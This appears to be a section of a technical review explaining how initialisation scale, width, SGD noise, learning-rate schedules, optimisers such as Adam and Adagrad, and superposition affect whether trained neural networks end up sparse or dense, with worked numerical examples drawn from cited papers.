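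Woodworth and colleagues' general guarantees show the same imbalance. For the example with inputs 1 and 2, their theorem guarantees a sum of squares within 10% of the minimum if α is at least 6.4. It guarantees a sum of absolute values within 10% of the minimum only if α is below about 2 × 10⁻⁹. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, and here an α of 0.1 already brings the sum of absolute values within 5% of the minimum. However, they also prove that α has to be exponentially small for Q to match the ℓ1 norm closely for every set of coefficients.

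More layers make the sparse limit easier to reach. A network with three or more layers corresponds to writing each coefficient as a difference of cubes or higher powers instead of squares. α then needs to shrink only polynomially with the desired precision. The limits at small and large α stay the same, but the transition between them happens over a narrower range of α.

Training from very small weights can also take a long time to get going, because the gradient is close to zero when all the weights are. The extra training time can still be worthwhile, because a sparse fit can need fewer examples. If only r of d inputs matter, the ℓ1 fit can find a good rule from on the order of r log d examples, while the ℓ2 fit needs on the order of d.

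### How width and balance change the starting scale

Width can have the same effect as a larger starting scale. Woodworth and colleagues show this by giving each input k hidden units instead of two. Unit j has an incoming weight uᵢⱼ and an outgoing weight vᵢⱼ, and the coefficient is the sum of their products:

βᵢ = uᵢ₁vᵢ₁ + uᵢ₂vᵢ₂ + … + uᵢₖvᵢₖ

If the weights start at random values, the products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the starting coefficient grows only in proportion to √k. But how fast βᵢ responds to an error depends on the sum of the squared weights, which can't cancel and grows in proportion to k. With more units, each one has to change less to produce the same coefficient, and training moves towards the kernel regime. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) describes the effect as equivalent to multiplying the starting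 scale by √k.

Suppose the starting weights in the earlier example have a standard deviation of 0.01. With 200 units per input, the wide-network formula gives an equivalent α of 0.1, and training ends near the sparse fit, at about (0.10, 0.95). With 20,000 units per input, the equivalent α is 1, and training ends at about (0.39, 0.80). The wider network's coefficients still start close to zero, typically at about 0.014, so its initial output would not reveal the change.

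This comparison keeps the size of each starting weight fixed, whereas Glorot and He weights usually shrink as a network widens. If the variance of the weights falls in proportion to 1/k, the sum of squares stays the same and the effect disappears. In the first layer of Schoots and colleagues' fully connected network, the weights shrink too little to cancel the effect. With Glorot weights, the average sum of the squared weights leaving each pixel rises from about 0.07 in the narrowest network to 1.3 in the widest. With He weights, it rises from about 0.08 to 3.8.

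The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter in the kernel regime, which favours inputs whose weights start larger. In the example, doubling the starting weights of the first input moves the dense fit from (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 0.5). The sparse limit is still (0, 1), because the penalty there no longer depends on the relative sizes of the starting weights.

Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, examined the balance between layers. They let the incoming weight u and the outgoing weight v of each unit start at different sizes, and found that the outcome depends on u² + v², not just on the product uv. Two starts with the same product can therefore lead to different solutions:

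| Starting u and v | Product | u² + v² | Fit reached in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10, 0.95 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0001 | 0.38, 0.81 |

In the unbalanced case, the small outgoing weight has a large gradient because that gradient is proportional to the large incoming weight. The incoming weight has a much smaller gradient and changes less, so the network behaves almost like a linear model with only one trainable layer, which leads to the dense fit. In simulations with 100 examples and 1,000 inputs, only 5 of which mattered, unbalanced starts could prevent the network from reaching the sparse solution even when the overall scale was very small. Azulay and colleagues consider Glorot weights roughly balanced.

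### From the linear model to pruned networks

Applying this theory to the pruning results is an inference, though some of the results are consistent with it. He weights are larger than Glorot weights and gave denser networks, and widening the fully connected network raises the sum of squared starting weights per pixel and also enlarges the core. But the theory describes how training divides the work among a fixed set of coefficients. It doesn't predict what share of a ReLU network's weights magnitude pruning can remove, and in the fully connected network that share rose with width.

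The link between small starting weights and sparsity also depends on the architecture. Azulay and colleagues prove that a fully connected linear network with two layers of weights, started from vanishingly small weights, reaches the fit with the smallest sum of squares. In the example, this is the dense fit (0.4, 0.8), even though the features change during training. The diagonal network favours solutions that are sparse in the original inputs because it gives each input separate weights, whereas a fully connected network can mix its inputs freely and has no such built-in bias. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that a ReLU network can also start from very small weights and still end up using all its neurons.

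Training for longer can also change the regime. The losses usually used for classification approach zero but never reach it. In diagonal networks trained with such a loss, Moroshko and colleagues found that the effect of large starting weights eventually fades, but only at extremely low losses. The network leaves the kernel regime when ln(1/loss) becomes comparable to α^D, where D is the number of layers. In one problem with three training examples, a two-layer network with an α of 1 had to reach a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴ to get close to the sparse limit.

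Schoots and colleagues stopped training their fully connected networks at a loss of 0.2, where ln(1/loss) is only 1.6. If a similar relation holds in ReLU networks, the starting weights still had a strong influence when training stopped. That would fit the reading of the overlap figures in which most of the small weights in the widest network stayed small.

Woodworth and colleagues varied the starting scale in ordinary ReLU networks by multiplying standard starting weights by α. They trained a network with 5,000 hidden neurons on MNIST until it classified every training image correctly. The test error was about 1.4% when α was 2 or less and about 2.4% when α was 50 or more. The error was 2.7% when they trained only the output layer and kept the hidden layer frozen at its random values. So with large starting weights, the network performed only slightly better than one that learned no features.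 A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern.

In these experiments, standard He weights (an α of 1) put the networks just outside the kernel regime, so a moderate increase in the effective starting scale, such as from greater width, could matter in practice. The experiments measured test error and, in smaller networks, how far the features moved, but not how many weights the solutions used. A direct test would repeat the width experiment of Schoots and colleagues with starting weights between a hundredth and a hundred times the usual size, train every network to the same loss, and compare the sizes of the cores. If the kernel regime causes the density, the wide networks with the smallest starting weights should have much smaller cores than those with the largest.

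## Testing the effect of the optimiser, the learning rate and the length of training

The theory in the previous section left out noise. Woodworth and colleagues analysed gradient descent with infinitely small steps and found that the diagonal linear network reached a sparse fit only from small starting weights. SGD takes finite steps and estimates each gradient from a few examples, so its steps are partly random. This randomness can shrink weights that are not needed to fit the data, even if they start out fairly large.

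### How random changes can shrink a weight

Suppose each training step multiplies a weight by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The expected size of the weight stays the same. But a step up and a step down together multiply it by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so after 500 of each, the weight has only about 0.7% of its original size. (The expected size stays the same because a few runs with unusually many steps up end with enormous weights.)

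The weight shrinks because the random changes are proportional to its size. If each step added or subtracted a fixed amount, 500 increases and 500 decreases would cancel out. In the diagonal linear network, the changes are roughly proportional because each coefficient is a product u × v and the gradient for u is proportional to v. When both factors are close to zero, noise barely moves them, so they tend to stay there. Noise also affects the coefficients needed to fit the data, but when these shrink, the gradient of the loss pushes them back up.

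The noise also depends on the loss. With squared error, each example's gradient is proportional to the network's error on that example. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) shows that SGD is equivalent to gradient descent on the whole training set with random errors added to the targets, and that the variance of these errors is proportional to the loss. Once a network fits every example, the noise disappears and the shrinking stops. Training therefore has to spend a long time at a loss well above zero to remove many weights.

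### Large steps hold the loss at a plateau

Large steps can keep the loss high by overshooting the minimum. For example, suppose a network has one weight θ, an output of θ² and a target of 1. With a loss of ¼(1 − θ²)² and a step size of η, gradient descent changes the weight by ηθ(1 − θ²) at each step. Starting from 0.8 with a step size of 0.5, the weight moves to 0.944, then 0.995, and converges to 1. With a step size of 1.2, it jumps past 1 to about 1.15, falls back to 0.72, and eventually alternates between 0.73 and 1.14. The loss never reaches zero, but the weight doesn't diverge. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a certain range of step sizes, the same bouncing occurs in this kind of model when each step uses a random example.

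In a diagonal linear network with many inputs, and under suitable conditions on the data, the noise then has time during the plateau to shrink the coefficients outside the sparsest perfect fit towards zero exponentially fast, while the coefficients in that fit keep fluctuating around their correct values. When the step size is lowered, the fluctuations die down and the network settles on the sparse fit.

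Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the effect of large steps with 80 examples and 200 inputs, of which only 20 mattered. They compared a run with small steps to three runs that started with large steps and switched to smaller ones after 10%, 30% or 50% of training. The loss levelled off at about 0.03 during the large-step phase. The longer this phase lasted, the sparser the final solution and the lower its error on new data. Gradient descent on the whole training set, which has no noise, did not generally find the sparsest fit even with large steps.

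The starting weights in this experiment included values of 0.1, which are not especially small. Large noisy steps are therefore a more practical way to reach the rich regime than the tiny starting weights of the previous section, which can make training very slow to start.

### Fewer active features in deep networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that in ReLU networks noise reduces how strongly the output responds to each weight, except where the data require a response. A neuron's incoming weights affect the output only on examples that activate the neuron, so one way to reduce the response is to make the neuron active on fewer examples. The noise would then make activations sparse, without necessarily driving any weights to zero.

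They measured this with a feature sparsity coefficient, the average share of a layer's neurons that are active on an input. Neurons with a correlation of at least 0.95 count as one. A layer in which every neuron is active and distinct scores 100%. Despite the name, a lower score means a sparser layer.

The main experiments trained DenseNet-100, a deep convolutional network, on three sets of photographs, without weight decay or any other explicit penalty. Near the end of the network, the coefficient was typically 50% to 60% after training with small steps and 10% to 20% after training with larger ones. In the basic setup on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the test error was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. Sparsity and accuracy increased together, but Andriushchenko and colleagues note that one may not cause the other.

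A smaller experiment shows why these percentages can't be used to measure effective density. Researchers trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to fit a curve through 12 points. Longer training with large steps gave a curve with fewer bends, which they traced to zero activations, not zero weights. The coefficient also counts a group of matching neurons once, whereas magnitude pruning may keep them all.

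The learning rate could have affected the pruning results of Schoots and colleagues. They trained their fully connected networks with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001. Kumar trained the digit networks, which could lose far more of their weights, at a rate 30 times as high. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that at small learning rates, the early and middle layers of a deep network stay very close to their random starting values. This would fit one reading of the overlap figures, that most small weights in the widest digit network stayed small. However, the digit networks differed in other ways too, and nobody has repeated the width experiment at several learning rates.

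### Stochastic collapse

Noise can remove a whole neuron or merge it with another. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, start from the fact that SGD can't leave certain arrangements of the weights. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and its bias (a constant added to its sum) are all zero, their gradients are zero on every example, so the neuron stays off. This holds for any activation function that maps zero to zero, as most current ones do. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, their gradients are identical too, so they stay identical. In both cases the network behaves like a narrower one.

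Starting weights almost never have either arrangement exactly, so the question is whether training moves towards them. For a single weight θ, Chen and colleagues find that noise attracts it to zero when

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0

where L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero. D is half the variance of the random changes per unit of training time, and D″(0) measures how fast this grows as the weight moves away from zero. The second term is never negative, so it can outweigh a loss that pushes the weight away from zero.

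For example, the loss ¼(θ² − 1)² has minima at 1 and −1 and a peak between them at zero, where the curvature is −1. If the random changes have a standard deviation of ζ times the weight, D″(0) is ζ². When ζ is above √2, the weight collapses to zero and stays there, even though the loss is higher at zero than anywhere else between the two minima. The bias can therefore draw training to a simpler solution with a higher loss, not just select among solutions that fit equally well.

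Whether a neuron survives depends on how useful it is. Chen and colleagues analysed a network with a single neuron, one input and random errors in the targets. If the neuron's function has a slope of 1 at zero, its weights collapse from a nearby start when

ηζ²/2 > |Σxᵢyᵢ| / Σxᵢ²

where η is the learning rate and ζ is now the size of the random errors. The right-hand side is the slope, ignoring its sign, of the line through the origin that best fits the data. With a learning rate of 0.1 and errors of size 1, the neuron disappears if this slope is below 0.05. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 lowers the limit to 0.005.

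Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 to look for collapse in deep networks. They counted a neuron as vanished if the norm of its weights was below 10% of the largest in its layer, and two neurons as identical if their weights differed by no more than about 10% of their size. Several layers contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons, and higher learning rates usually left fewer independent ones. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons fell sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512. They take this as a sign that collapse counteracts excess capacity.

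Duplicated neurons can explain both this result and the growing cores found by Schoots and colleagues, although the two look like opposites. Pruning without retraining can't replace two copies of a neuron with one, so a network can have few independent neurons and still have a large core. Vanished neurons don't have this effect, because magnitude pruning removes their weights early.

The noise in SGD is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size (the number of examples per step), so in theory smaller batches should also cause more collapse. In the deep networks, however, changing the batch size had a complicated effect on the number of independent neurons.

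### Learning rates that are too large

The effect of the learning rate can also reverse. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) trained networks at a wide range of learning rates and then continued training at a small one. They distinguish rates at which training converges, rates at which the loss hovers at some level, and rates at which the network learns nothing.

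In one experiment, each input contained 16 features, any one of which was enough to determine the class. The researchers then tested the networks on inputs where only one feature was informative. After training at low learning rates, the networks used all 16 features about equally, but none reliably. Just above the rate at which training stops converging, they relied much more on a few features than on the rest. As the rate increased further, they gradually lost the ability to use any feature.

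Image classifiers followed a similar pattern. A ResNet-18 trained at learning rates just above the convergence limit relied mostly on medium-sized detail in the photographs, and this preference weakened at higher rates. Initial rates in about the same range, just above the limit, also gave the best accuracy after the switch to a small rate.

"Sparse" here means that a network relies on few properties of its input, which is different from having few active neurons or few nonzero weights. Sadrtdinov and colleagues leave open whether these networks could be replaced by smaller ones. Their results suggest that, in a comparison of only two learning rates, the higher rate could appear to give either sparser or denser solutions, depending on where the rates lie relative to the convergence limit.

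### Adam and the largest weight

Most language models are trained with Adam or its relatives instead of plain SGD. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the weight by

−η m / √v

If a weight's gradient stays the same for a while, m/√v is close to +1 or −1, so the weight moves by about η per step whatever the size of its gradient.

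The effect is easiest to see in the two-weight problem from the first section, where the inputs are 2 and 1 and the target is 5. Gradient descent ended at (2, 1) because the first weight's gradient was always twice the second's. If both weights move by equal amounts from zero, they end at (1.67, 1.67). This solution has the smallest maximum weight of all the perfect fits.

Classification needs a slightly different description because the usual losses approach zero without reaching it, so the weights can grow forever and only their relative sizes matter in the long run. A margin measures how clearly a classifier gets its least certain training example right, relative to the size of its weights. For a linear classifier, it is the smallest correct output divided by a norm of the weights. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute weight, so maximising the ℓ∞ margin means making the smallest correct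 output as large as possible under a cap on the absolute value of every weight.

Suppose the only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and belongs to the positive class. The output is 2w₁ + w₂, and three sets of weights have these margins:

| Weights | Output | ℓ1 margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | **2** | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 1.67 | **2.24** | 2.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 2.12 | **3** |

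The ℓ1 margin is largest for the sparse weights. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the second weight can grow to the size of the first without increasing the norm, so leaving it at zero gives a smaller output than the norm allows. The contrast grows with the number of weights. For a linear classifier with 1,000 weights and 100 training examples, there is always a solution with the best ℓ1 margin in which at least 900 weights are zero. There is also always a solution with the best ℓ∞ margin in which at least 901 weights share the largest magnitude, so magnitude pruning would have no basis for choosing among them.

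Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend the result that Adam is biased toward a large ℓ∞ margin from linear classifiers to a class of deep networks. They prove that if the learning rate decays fast enough and the relative sizes of the weights converge, Adam reaches a point that satisfies the standard conditions for a maximum of the ℓ∞ margin, though it may be only a local maximum. The proof leaves out the small constant that Adam normally adds to its denominator.

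The same paper covers Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices. Any matrix has a set of input directions, each of which it stretches by some factor and maps to an output direction. Muon sets all these factors to 1 in its averaged gradient, so the update is equally strong in every direction. The corresponding margin uses the largest stretch factor of any weight matrix in the network as its norm.

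Muon's bias therefore spreads the solution over directions, but not necessarily over weights. For example, if the averaged gradient is a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, Muon's update has 1 and 1 on the diagonal. This update treats both directions equally, even though half of its entries are still zero.

Gronich and Vardi trained networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as even or odd. Each optimiser tended to produce the largest margin when margins were measured in its own norm. Networks trained with Adam and a related method had the largest ℓ∞ margins, and those trained with Muon had the largest margin in Muon's norm. Gronich and Vardi did not prune the networks, so their results are only indirect evidence about density.

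### Adam's bias depends on the schedule

In a follow-up, Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, show that the ℓ∞ bias depends on how fast the learning rate decays. They consider rates proportional to t^α, where t is the training time. An α of 0 keeps the rate constant, and a more negative α makes it fall faster. For a network with L layers and no biases, the behaviour changes at α = 1/L − 1 and α = 1/L − ½. With three layers, this gives:

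| Learning rate | Adam's bias late in training |
|---|---|
| Falls faster than t^(−0.67) | ℓ∞ margin |
| Falls at a rate between t^(−0.67) and t^(−0.17) | ℓ∞ margin, if the gradient settles into a direction with no zero entries |
| Falls more slowly than t^(−0.17), or stays constant | A weighted ℓ2 margin that differs from run to run |

The change comes from v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. When the learning rate stays high, the gradients eventually shrink so fast that old gradients dominate v. Each weight's v then falls at the same rate, so the ratios between the weights' values of v stay constant. From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a fixed step size for each weight, determined by the gradients earlier in the run.

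In the example with inputs 2 and 1, frozen step sizes in the ratio 1 to 4 would lead to weights in the ratio 2 to 4, which is a dense solution. Step sizes in the ratio 100 to 1 would lead to weights in the ratio 200 to 1, which is close to sparse. Gronich and Vardi prove that, for deep linear networks in this regime, no margin based on a fixed norm describes where Adam ends up in every run.

Experiments with three-layer ReLU networks trained on 1,024 images of digits tested the predictions. The fastest learning-rate decay, t^(−0.7), gave the largest ℓ∞ margins. Constant and nearly constant learning rates gave small margins that shrank as training went on. The schedules ranked in the same order with standard initialisation and the usual constant in Adam's denominator.

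This limits what the ℓ∞ result can explain about Schoots and colleagues' convolutional networks. These networks have five layers of weights, so with a constant learning rate they would be well inside the regime without an ℓ∞ bias. The theory also describes training at extremely low losses (the experiments reached 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰), whereas Schoots and colleagues stopped training when the validation loss was lowest.

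### A setting in which Adam finds sparser solutions

Adam can also favour sparsity more strongly than SGD. In *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) studied training that continues after a network has fitted its data, with fresh random errors in the targets. The errors keep the weights moving slowly among the solutions that fit. SGD drifts towards solutions where the total curvature of the loss is small, while Adam drifts towards those where the sum of the square roots of the individual weights' curvatures is small.

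In a diagonal linear network, these curvatures correspond to the sizes of the coefficients. SGD therefore favours a small value of Σ|βᵢ|, and Adam a small value of Σ√|βᵢ|. A leftover coefficient of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the first sum but 0.1 to the second, so Adam has a stronger bias against many small coefficients.

The test used a problem with 10,000 inputs, only 50 of which mattered. Adam's error on new data dropped abruptly towards zero at about 420 training examples. SGD's error fell more gradually and took more examples to get as low.

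Adam's advantage depends on each weight affecting the curvature separately, as it does on average in the diagonal network. When the researchers trained networks whose output is a product of full weight matrices, Adam did worse than SGD on new data, with both two and five layers. The correct solution was a low-rank matrix, which SGD's bias suits better. The theory also requires Adam's average of squared gradients to change very slowly.

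This result does not contradict the ℓ∞ result, which concerns classifiers whose weights keep growing, without random errors in the targets. This one concerns regression models that have already reached an exact fit. Neither result shows that Adam generally makes networks dense or sparse.

### More varied features with Adam

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, studied what the neurons represent. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to separate two classes of points in a plane. The first class formed a single cluster on the left, and the second formed two clusters on the right, one above the other. The horizontal position was enough to classify most points, but the best boundary also used the vertical position.

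With gradient descent, every neuron turned to point left or right, so the network ignored the vertical position and drew a straight boundary. With Adam, the neurons settled into three directions, one for each cluster, and the boundary had a bend. The researchers prove both outcomes for simplified versions of the algorithms, in which Adam has no running averages and uses only the sign of each gradient. The vertical part of the gradient is often small, but this version of Adam ignores its size and takes the same step vertically as horizontally.

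They also added a coloured patch to digit images so that the colour indicated the class, then swapped the colours in the test images. The network trained with Adam classified 86% of these correctly, compared with 66.6% for SGD, evidently because it had learned more about the digits and relied less on the patch. In another test, each image combined a simple digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit usually but not always matched the class. The networks trained with Adam retained more information about the photographs than those trained with SGD.

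A network that represents more properties of its input may need more of its neurons to do different things, which could make its solution denser. Learning more features could also leave each neuron with a narrower role, which would be sparsity in the third sense from the first section. Vasudeva and colleagues didn't count weights or active neurons.

### Adam and Adagrad on the same convolutional network

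Schoots and colleagues provide a comparison of two optimisers by weight density. They trained the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with Adam and with Adagrad, which divides each step by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients, so its steps shrink over time. The effective densities were:

| Width | Adam | Adagrad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.8% | 55.8% |
| 0.5 | 54.0% | 32.1% |
| 1 | 43.0% | 29.3% |
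| 2 | 36.4% | 29.5% |

Adagrad's solutions are sparser at every width, by 22 percentage points in the narrowest networks and 7 in the widest. Adagrad also produced sparser activations than Adam in Park's small digit networks, at nearly the same accuracy.

The stopping points make the cause hard to identify. Schoots and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data with Adam and 25 with Adagrad, then used the version of each network with the lowest validation loss. Because the Adam networks differed in accuracy before pruning, a 5% fall meant a different accuracy threshold at each width. The researchers suggest this may partly explain why the pruning curves overlap more for Adagrad.

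The learning rates also differed by a factor of 500 (0.0002 for Adam and 0.1 for Adagrad). In Adagrad's basic form, the first step moves every weight that has a nonzero gradient by the full learning rate. (Some versions start the sum of squared gradients above zero, which makes the first steps much smaller.) In the layer that holds most of this network's weights, the starting weights are no larger than about 0.019, so a first step of 0.1 would be more than five times the largest weight, while Adam's would be about 1% of it. Adagrad may therefore have produced sparser solutions because it erased the random starting weights, rather than because of how it adapts its later steps. Training both optimisers at several learning rates and pruning them at the same loss would separate these possibilities.

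### Longer training and competing subnetworks

A network can become sparser long after its training loss has stopped improving much. This is clearest in grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to classify new ones correctly. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) examined this on sparse parity. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the label is the product of a few entries in fixed positions, with the rest irrelevant.

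Merrill and colleagues found two largely separate subnetworks. Early in training, a dense one determined the predictions and did poorly on new inputs. Then a small group of neurons grew rapidly while the rest slowly shrank, and this sparse subnetwork took over at about the time the network began to generalise. The same run therefore passed through a dense solution and then a sparse one, and both fitted the training data.

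Grokking experiments commonly use weight decay, which shrinks neurons that no longer help to reduce the loss. A sparse solution that takes over under weight decay is therefore weaker evidence of a default bias towards sparsity than one that takes over without it. Sparse parity is also an unusual task, because a few inputs fully determine the label and the rest are useless for predicting it.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of training length on networks trained on photographs. At a learning rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps. They continued at this rate for different lengths of time before lowering it to 0.01. The longer they waited, the fewer independent neurons remained and the higher the test accuracy was after they lowered the rate.

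Their theory for linear networks suggests why waiting to lower the learning rate helps. The network learns patterns in its data as separate components, and noise suppresses any component whose strength is below ηζ²/2. If ζ is 1, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers this threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, so a component of strength 0.02 shrinks before the drop and can grow after it. By the formula, 1,000 steps at the high rate typically shrink it to about 0.25% of its size, and recovery takes about 20,000 steps at the low rate. After 2,000 steps at the high rate, recovery takes about 40,000. If training ends sooner, the component stays close to zero even though the noise no longer suppresses it.

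Schoots and colleagues stopped training their fully connected networks at a loss of 0.2, which left little time for slow processes of this kind. They found large cores at that stage, but longer training might have produced smaller ones.

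## Testing whether superposition explains dense solutions

Dense solutions could be caused by the task as well as by parts of the training procedure such as the starting weights and the optimiser. A task may have far more useful features than a network has neurons. The network could then use every neuron, by giving features overlapping directions, and still leave some features out. Widening the network would make room for more features, and training would use the new neurons too. On this account, each extra weight lowers the loss a little.

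Most of the evidence comes from a toy model in which the researchers choose the features themselves.

### The toy model of superposition

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is absent (xᵢ = 0) with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A high S is called feature sparsity, which is a property of the data, not the network.

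The network has to squeeze the n numbers into a smaller number m and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W has m rows and n columns, and its column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. The network reads the features back out with the same weights (Wᵀ), adds a constant bᵢ to each output and applies ReLU. The loss is

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so errors on important features cost more.

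The smallest case has two features and one dimension. With weights of 1 and 0, the network drops the second feature and can only output that feature's average value. With weights of 1 and −1, it keeps both, and the hidden number is x₁ − x₂. If only the first feature is present, at 0.8, the outputs before ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns the second into the correct answer, 0. If both are present, at 0.8 and 0.5, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, both wrong.

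Overlapping therefore costs nothing unless the features occur together. For two equally important features, the average losses are:

| How often each feature is present | Loss if the second is dropped | Loss if the two overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% of the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% of the time | 0.031 | 0.003 |

The switch happens when each feature is present about 57% of the time. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the switch happens at 16%, because the overlap now harms an important feature to benefit a much less important one.

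The switch depends on ReLU. Without it, the −0.8 would count as an error even when the first feature is present alone, and a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of importance and frequency, and found abrupt changes between dropping a feature, overlapping it with another and giving it the whole dimension.

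### Five features in two dimensions

A network with two dimensions for five features of varying importance represented more of the features when they were present less often. When they were always present, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When they were present 20% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 10%, it represented all five, in directions that form a pentagon.

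Elhage and colleagues measure the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets with

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The sum includes the feature itself, so a feature at right angles to all the others gets 1. In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with an overlap of 0.31, and two features at 144 degrees, with an overlap of −0.81. The sum of squares is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, so each feature gets 1/2.5, or 2/5 of a dimension.

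If one feature has its full value of 1, the outputs are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each neighbour and 0 for the other two. A negative bias can remove the false outputs of 0.31. With biases of −0.45 and direction vectors about 1.2 long, the feature's output is still 1 and the other four are 0. But a feature with a value of 0.5 then produces an output of only 0.28, so trained networks have a slight negative bias that balances the two errors.

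The three solutions divide the same two dimensions differently:

| How often features are present | Fraction of a dimension per feature | Total | Fewest nonzero weights in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 of 10 |
| 20% of the time | ½, ½, ½, ½, 0 | 2 | 4 of 10 |
| 10% of the time | ⅖, ⅖, ⅖, ⅖, ⅖ | 2 | 9 of 10 |

The network uses both dimensions fully in every row, with anywhere from two to nine weights, so a layer can use all its dimensions without being dense. The values in the last column apply only when the directions line up with the hidden units as closely as possible. Nothing in this model makes them line up, because rotating the hidden layer leaves the outputs unchanged.

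Applying ReLU to the hidden layer as well favors solutions in which features line up with neurons. In a version with ten features and five neurons, when features were common, five of them got a neuron each and the network dropped the other five. When features were present 4% of the time or less, each of the ten corresponded to a pair of neurons. This raised the number of substantial weights from 5 to about 20 out of 50, so in this model rarer features lead to denser weights.

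Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. If so, a dense layer would approximate a wide sparse layer, and researchers could test this by training one to imitate the other.

### Capacity and diminishing returns

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the fractions of a dimension as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

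Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

This is the same quantity as Dᵢ, with the top and bottom multiplied by the squared length of Wᵢ. Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. If extra capacity always lowers the loss, the best solution uses all the available capacity.

Whether features share a dimension depends on whether returns to capacity diminish or increase. Suppose two identical features can split one dimension, and giving a feature capacity C lowers the loss by √C. Splitting the dimension equally lowers the loss by 2√0.5 ≈ 1.41, while giving it all to one feature lowers the loss by only 1. Sharing is better here because returns diminish, with the first half of the dimension lowering the loss by 0.71 for a given feature and the second half by only 0.29. If capacity C lowers the loss by C² instead, returns increase. An equal split then lowers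 the loss by only 0.5 in total, so it is better to give one feature the whole dimension, which still lowers the loss by 1.

With many features, the best division of capacity makes a little more equally valuable for every feature that has only part of a dimension. Some features would still benefit more than that from extra capacity when they already have a full dimension, so they don't share it. Others would benefit less even from their first bit of capacity, so the network doesn't represent them.

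Scherlis and colleagues solve this exactly for a network that squares each neuron's summed input and must compute a weighted sum of squared features. Returns diminish if the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare large values, is above 3. For a feature that is zero, or plus or minus a fixed amount, kurtosis is 1 divided by the probability that the feature is nonzero, so such features share dimensions only if they are nonzero less than a third of the time.

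Suppose there are two neurons and four such features, with importances of 2, 1, 1 and 0.3, each present 10% of the time. The formula gives the features capacities of 1, ½, ½ and 0. If each feature were present half the time instead, the most important feature and one of the next two would get a full dimension each, and the network would ignore the others. In both cases the capacities add up to two.

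### Storing data points instead of features

A network can also use its capacity to store individual training examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the toy model on a fixed set of examples instead of an endless supply. The data had 10,000 features, each present 0.1% of the time, and the network had two dimensions. They scaled all the examples to the same length.

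With few training examples, the hidden vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon, while the feature directions formed no clear pattern. Five examples, for instance, formed a pentagon, and each got 2/5 of a dimension. With many examples, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. In between, the solutions were messy, and the loss on new data rose and then fell as the number of examples grew.

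Adam Jermyn, who replicated the experiment, looked for what determines when the network switches from learning examples to learning features. Changing the weight decay did not affect this, but changing how often features occurred did. The network learned features once the training set contained each one about 10 times. In another test, one example that appeared five times in a set of 30,000 replaced one of the five features.

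A falling test loss does not prove that a network has learned features. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, repeated the experiment with 1,000 features and up to 40,000 examples. The test loss peaked at 500 examples and then fell. With 40,000 examples it was still 0.9932, slightly worse than the 0.9924 from always guessing the average training example.

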